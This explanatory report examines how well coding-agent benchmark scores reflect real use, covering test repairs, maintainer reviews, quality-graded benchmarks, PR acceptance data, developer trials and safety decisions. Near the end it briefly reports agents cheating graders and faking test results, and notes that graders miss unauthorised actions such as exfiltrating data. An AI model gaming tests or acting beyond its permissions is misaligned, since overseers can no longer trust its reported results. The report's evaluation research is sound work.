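Benchmark makers can also repair the tests. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, includes repairs to tests that were too strict and to tests that were too lenient. In one task, the tests required the program to convert a type of text that the description never asked it to convert. After the repair, three patches by an Opus model passed. In another, the tests checked only some of the errors that the description covered, and the repaired tests rejected a patch that had passed. The makers also hid parts of the description in 56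 tasks because those parts gave away details of the solution.

Several new benchmarks have more than one reviewer check each task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) accepts a task description only if three models from different companies agree that it covers what the hidden tests require. The models see the tests but not the gold patch, and seeing the tests may make a vague description look clearer than it is. *SWE-sweep* (2026) had four people review the tests for 50 bugs. For every bug, at least three of the four considered the tests fair, and all four did for 47 of the bugs.

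Checking each patch individually, as *TestJack* does, catches faults that nobody anticipated, but it costs more. *TestJack* also tries a cheaper method, which audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. This method cost about $4,000 for three benchmarks, 85% less than auditing every patch, and found 72% of the false passes that the full audit found. However, the full audit confirmed only half of the cheaper method's rejections, so using that method alone would create many new false failures.

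*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* proposes that agents supply a computer-checkable proof that their code meets a formal specification, instead of being graded by tests on a sample of inputs. This would rule out patches that work only on the tested inputs. But somebody has to write the specification, and if it omits a requirement or includes one that the issue doesn't mention, the same grading errors return.

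### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes that anyone who publishes scores follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, list details that the tests require but the task descriptions don't mention, explain what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and state how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report separate scores for the two parts.

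Neither of OpenAI's audits meets this standard, because OpenAI published its totals but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could calculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone and see which of the 82 faulty tasks in Verified the best models pass. Other reviewers could check whether those tasks are unfair. Princeton HAL does part of this for τ-bench by publishing scores on both the full and the clean sets of airline tasks.

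An audit trail can leak answers. A developer could use a list of the names that hidden tests require to train a model to pass those tests. Publishing only a verdict and a fault type for each task would reveal much less and still let readers compute the cleaner score. Publishing attacks on the grader raises the same problem, but Dan and colleagues published the exploits they had seen while building SWE-Bench Pro V2, and their countermeasures, because other benchmark makers need to know what to defend against.

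## What a benchmark score says about an agent in use

A company may read that an agent passes 90% of a benchmark's tasks and expect it to do about 90% of a similar job well. That expectation rests on four assumptions:

1. Work that passes the grader is good enough to use.
2. The benchmark's tasks resemble the job.
3. The agent will have the same scaffold, budget and permissions as in the test.
4. The people around the agent will make its work neither easier nor harder.

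If any of these is false, the score may be too high or too low for the job in question.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR (2026) had four active maintainers of SWE-bench projects review patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

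Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that rate as the human standard and divided the models' rates by it:

adjusted merge rate = share of patches that maintainers would merge / 0.68

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the hidden-test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the hidden tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

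Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. In other cases the patch broke other code or did not fix the issue, so the hidden tests had given a false pass.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
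|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These are rough estimates, because most tasks in Verified are short and METR had to extrapolate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

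Maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that had already been merged (the gold patches), so their standard may seem too strict to be useful. METR therefore tried a looser one, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their hidden-test scores, so inconsistent reviewing is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

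Other features of the study could have widened or narrowed the gap. Maintainers may have recognised some gold patches, which would set the human standard too high and make the models look worse. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. But METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing, so one person's strictness could have affected the average. METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches, and expects better prompting to fix many of the faults.

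### Benchmarks that grade code quality

FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench are attempts to build a reviewer's judgement into the grader. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding models. Lu and colleagues worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects on 150 tasks. The maintainers divided the grading criteria for each task into blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and less important measures of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

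Besides running hidden tests, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, just as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests do. It can also limit which files the agent changes and how much it changes them, and a language model reviews the style. When a solution uses unexpected function names, another language model can adapt the tests to it, which reduces false failures.

In one task, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the standard error stream. This makes no difference to the output now, but if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first lines would go there. The maintainer considered this flaw serious enough to block the patch, but the patch would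 have passed an ordinary test of the program's output.

When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

FrontierCode scores don't estimate how many patches a project would merge, because the benchmark's standard may be higher than the project's own. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found mistakes in the merged code. Running merged human patches through the grader, as METR had its maintainers review such patches, would measure the gap between the two standards.

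Cognition has an interest in the results, but they don't obviously favour its own model. Its SWE-2 fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. A harder benchmark does support Cognition's view that coding agents still need better products around them. Lu and colleagues chose not to release the tasks, so outsiders cannot check the claim that the grader makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro's.

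Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, developed Senior SWE-Bench with Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The benchmark reports the rate of basic solves, which pass every test of behaviour, and the rate of tasteful solves, which must also meet a task-specific rubric, avoid bloated code, follow the project's practices and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge quality, and Snorkel AI calibrated the judging against human reviewers.

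The 34.7% on which three models tied in July 2026 was the tasteful rate. One of them, Claude Opus 5, had a basic rate of 62.1%, so Ehrenberg's results show that nearly half of its working solutions failed on quality. By late November, Snorkel AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 first:

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic solves that are also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
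| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 2.1% | 22% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The quality checks generally reject fewer of the newer models' working solutions, but they still reject more than a third of the leading model's. The judges are language models applying thresholds that Snorkel AI chose, so a different panel would change the exact share. Still, their results and those of METR's human reviewers both indicate that passing tests is a much lower standard than producing code a project would want to keep.

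### Whether the tasks resemble the job

Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as restructuring of existing code. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra et al., 2025) studied what 15,000 users of OpenHands asked their agent to do. Most asked it to fix bugs, as in SWE-bench, or to create programs from scratch, which SWE-bench doesn't test. Python was the most common language but accounted for about 30% of the work. Users sent a median of ten messages per session, whereas a SWE-bench agent gets one task description and no replies.

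Real requests are also less complete. Snorkel AI compares a 549-character task description of its own with a 5,888-character one from SWE-Bench Pro. In the short one, a database backlog keeps growing until someone restarts the system, and the agent has to find out why. The long one lists how each function should treat semicolons, brackets and empty text. A developer who could write the long version would already have done much of the work of solving the task.

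An agent's benchmark score depends partly on how the tasks are worded. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrote benchmark problems to resemble real users' requests and found that this could change measured performance substantially. Stating the desired behaviour and the reason for the request helped most. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites experiments with vaguer versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the number of tasks agents resolved also depended on whether they could ask for clarification. An agent in use may therefore do worse than its score suggests if requests are vague, or better if it can ask the user questions.

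An agent's success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), projects accepted 84.0% of agents' pull requests for routine chores and 82.1% for documentation, but only 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. Reviewers may be less strict about documentation, so these figures don't measure difficulty alone. Still, an average dominated by easier jobs is a poor guide for a company that wants an agent to speed up slow code.

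### Different tools, budgets and permissions

Agents often run in a different scaffold from the one used in the test, and the scaffold can affect the score as much as the model's size does. CAIS tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, both with a plain command line and in Codex. The smallest, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 37.4% with the command line and 52.1% in Codex, which was higher than the full-size model's 50.5% with the command line.

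A scaffold can also change after the test, and a published score applies to only one version. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines this by running one fixed model through 35 successive releases of the same coding tool. A company could run a smaller version of this test by repeating a few of its own tasks after each update.

Leaderboards usually report each model at its best setting, which may not be the one customers pay for. FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench test several levels of reasoning effort and publish the highest score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, models on that benchmark also run in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Models with the same score can also differ in cost. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same tasteful rate in July, but their output cost an average of $2.98 per task for Fable 5 and $0.99 for Sol.

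An agent's permissions in use can be tighter or looser than in a benchmark. In a benchmark, the agent typically works in a disposable container, where it can run any command without causing lasting damage. Some employers require approval for each command, which slows the agent down but catches mistakes. Others give it access to live systems, where a command that would have been harmless in the test can delete customers' data.

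### How people change the result

Agents' pull requests on GitHub are a large source of evidence from real projects. *Acceptance* here means that somebody merged the proposed change.

| Pull requests | Acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 82.6% | *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* |
| By people, infrastructure code only | 78.9% | *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* |
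| By OpenAI Codex | 77.9% | *Comparing AI Coding Agents* |
| By OpenAI Codex | 83% | *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* |
| By GitHub Copilot | 68.0% | *Comparing AI Coding Agents* |
| By GitHub Copilot | 55.0% | *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* |
| By GitHub Copilot | 45% | *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* |

The first human figure, from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), covers 6,149 pull requests. The second, from *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), covers 199,343. Copilot's rate ranges from 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) to 68.0% elsewhere, so the result depends heavily on which pull requests are included and how they are averaged. Codex does about as well as people, but the data would miss its failures if users discard bad work before opening a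 pull request, as they may.

A fairer comparison uses pull requests from the same developers and projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites such a study by Watanabe and colleagues, in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones. Even in this comparison, developers may give an agent different tasks from the ones they keep for themselves.

People often contribute to an agent's success. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) is based on a manual reading of 717 agent pull requests. In some successful cases, reviewers had guided the agent with feedback or added their own code. The study concludes that merge rates reflect both the agent's ability and the project's way of working.

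An agent's good work can also go unused because people don't attend to it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers more than 33,000 agent pull requests and finds that the rejected ones were most often abandoned, meaning they closed after little or no human attention. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents and people in the same repositories and finds that someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Once approved, both kinds were equally likely to be merged. In one case, Devin opened a pull request and an automated review appeared two minutes later. No approval followed, and eight days later Devin closed the request for inactivity.

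Many merges involve no visible review. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% of agent pull requests in popular repositories had either no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, but a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality if nobody checked the work.

### Field trials with developers

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because chance determines which tasks involve AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects where they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. When developers used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude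 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, so their scores did not indicate that a slowdown was likely.

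The trial tested AI under difficult conditions. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew the code so well that an assistant had little to add. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR calls the data very weak evidence because some developers and tasks were left out. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without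 AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The estimates therefore probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. This supports the idea that the missing tasks would have raised the average, but it doesn't show by how much.

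Larger datasets suggest that output has grown, though they lack a control group. Epoch AI examined 7,524 merged pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository, using language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing share of contributors' days, the estimates totaled more than 24 hours. The method measures the size of the changes but not whether anyone needed them.

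More output can also mean more work for others. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. As teams adopted more AI, they merged more pull requests, but median review time rose by 441.5% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, also cites Faros and notes that review time and incidents grew several times faster than the gains. Teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways, such as taking on riskier projects, so AI may not have caused all of the increase.

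Zhou and colleagues' experiment with human customers is the nearest equivalent to a field trial for customer-service agents, but it used invented orders and measured success with τ-bench's grader. A company would want to know how many customers contact it again about the same problem, how many refunds it has to reverse and how many people give up. Independent figures on these outcomes are much harder to get than figures on pull requests, because companies' service records, unlike GitHub's records, are not public.

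### Do higher-scoring models do better in use?

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tested whether developers got less done when they lost access to a higher-scoring model. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

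The statistical model estimates the chance that a pull request is merged within seven days, allowing for differences between developers and between dates. It estimates that access to Fable 5 raised that chance by 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 and found that the merge rate fell by 0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%).

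This is the most direct test of whether a higher score leads to more finished work, but its main measure, the share of pull requests merged, had little room to improve. In the week before an upgrade, 94.5% of developers' pull requests were already being merged, so even a perfect model could have added only 5.5 percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them merged 95% themselves, and the typical wait was under half an hour. The measure also counts a weaker model's patch that a developer spent an afternoon correcting the same as a patch that was right immediately.

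Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension, so users had little time to change how they worked. After access returned, only 26.9% of their pull requests mentioned Fable 5. The results are good evidence against a large effect on how often developers merge their own work. They don't show whether the stronger model saved time or produced better code, and the interval for weekly output includes a useful gain.

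Satisfaction ratings are more sensitive to such differences. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues let OpenHands users rate the agent after each piece of work and compared different models and scaffold designs. Stronger models raised satisfaction by 6% to 8%, while changes to the scaffold changed it by less than 3%. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven kinds of task. METR's maintainers likewise thought less of GPT-5's code than its test scores would suggest. Users rated only about 5% of sessions. Several of the researchers work for the company behind OpenHands, though it has no clear reason to prefer one outside model over another.

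The best evidence that scores carry real information is the agreement between benchmarks whose tasks and graders differ. Six models have scores on both FrontierCode 2.0 and Senior SWE-Bench:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful solves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 36.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 27.7% |
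| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 20.2% |

The two rankings are the same except that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon swap places, and they are only 0.3 points apart on Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also lead on ExpertCrowd-SWE. This agreement would be unlikely if each score mostly reflected memorised answers or the quirks of one grader. A model that does better on several of these benchmarks is probably better at programming, even if no single score predicts how much a team will gain from using the model.

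A low score can also rule out some uses. An agent that can't fix small, clearly described bugs in well-tested Python projects is unlikely to manage vaguer requests in a company's private code. This holds only if the testers gave the agent a suitable scaffold and enough time. A high score supports a narrower claim. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that saturating SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. Current models have reached that level, but METR found that a working fix may still need tidying before a project will merge it.

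### What the scores leave out

**Rare, costly errors.** If an agent completes n independent tasks without a disaster, the highest disaster rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 / n

For the 500 tasks in Verified, the limit is 0.6%. An agent that handles 10,000 jobs a month could therefore cause up to about 60 disasters a month and still have caused none on the benchmark. This limit assumes that the test offers the same opportunities for harm as the job, which a container with no customer data does not.

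**Security.** Hidden tests catch a security hole only if somebody wrote a test for it. An automated audit of FrontierCode 2.0 found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged, so an agent's patch can match the gold patch and still be unsafe. FrontierCode 2.0 includes tasks about security patches, but a good score on those doesn't mean that an agent writes secure code when nobody mentions security.

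SWE-bench's grader receives only the final patch, so it can't detect unauthorised actions, such as reading files the agent had no reason to open or sending data elsewhere. Senior SWE-Bench checks for one kind of misconduct, cheating the grader, but excludes the runs that cheated from its results. In July, Ehrenberg also dropped five tasks from the leaderboard because not every top model had an honest run on them. These exclusions make the comparison of programming skill fairer, but a company would also want to know how often each agent cheated, since an agent that fakes a test result at work is worse than one that admits failure.

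A benchmark grades a patch as soon as the agent submits it, but poor structure causes maintenance problems months later, when another developer has to change the code. FrontierCode's blockers and Senior SWE-Bench's quality checks rely on experts or language models to predict those problems. Testing the predictions would require following merged patches for a year or more and recording how often developers had to repair or remove them.

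### Coding scores in safety decisions

OpenAI uses coding evaluations in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. Coding ability matters for safety because a model that can do long software projects alone might also speed up AI research or help with cyberattacks. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI does not say whether the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro affected any decision.

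The kind of error that matters depends on the claim the score is used to support. If a developer argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the risk is underestimating it. Tests that reject correct work, an unsuitable scaffold or a small budget would all make the argument look stronger than it is. Testers should repair the tasks and try several scaffolds. They should also allow many attempts, because an attacker can retry until something works.

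A low score for code quality gives little reassurance about misuse, because someone writing malicious software doesn't care whether it follows a project's conventions or whether a maintainer would merge it. Claude Opus 5.5's basic rate on Senior SWE-Bench, 61.8%, is therefore more relevant to that risk than its tasteful rate of 39.3%. A saturated benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified can't support a claim that a model is weak, because the score doesn't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the benchmark's tasks.

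If the developer instead argues that an agent is dependable enough to work with little supervision, the risk is overestimating it, mainly because of false passes, memorised answers and unusually helpful simulated customers. Testers should use the scaffold and permissions that the agent will have in use, and require success on every attempt (pass^k) where a single failure would be serious. They also need to record the agent's actions, not just the end state.

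Both arguments need more than a score to establish a level of risk. No published result shows what score on FrontierCode or SWE-Bench Pro would mean that a model could automate a research team's work. METR's trials come closer to measuring this, but the second produced unreliable estimates because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the work where AI helps most, but developers would then be doing work they hadn't chosen.
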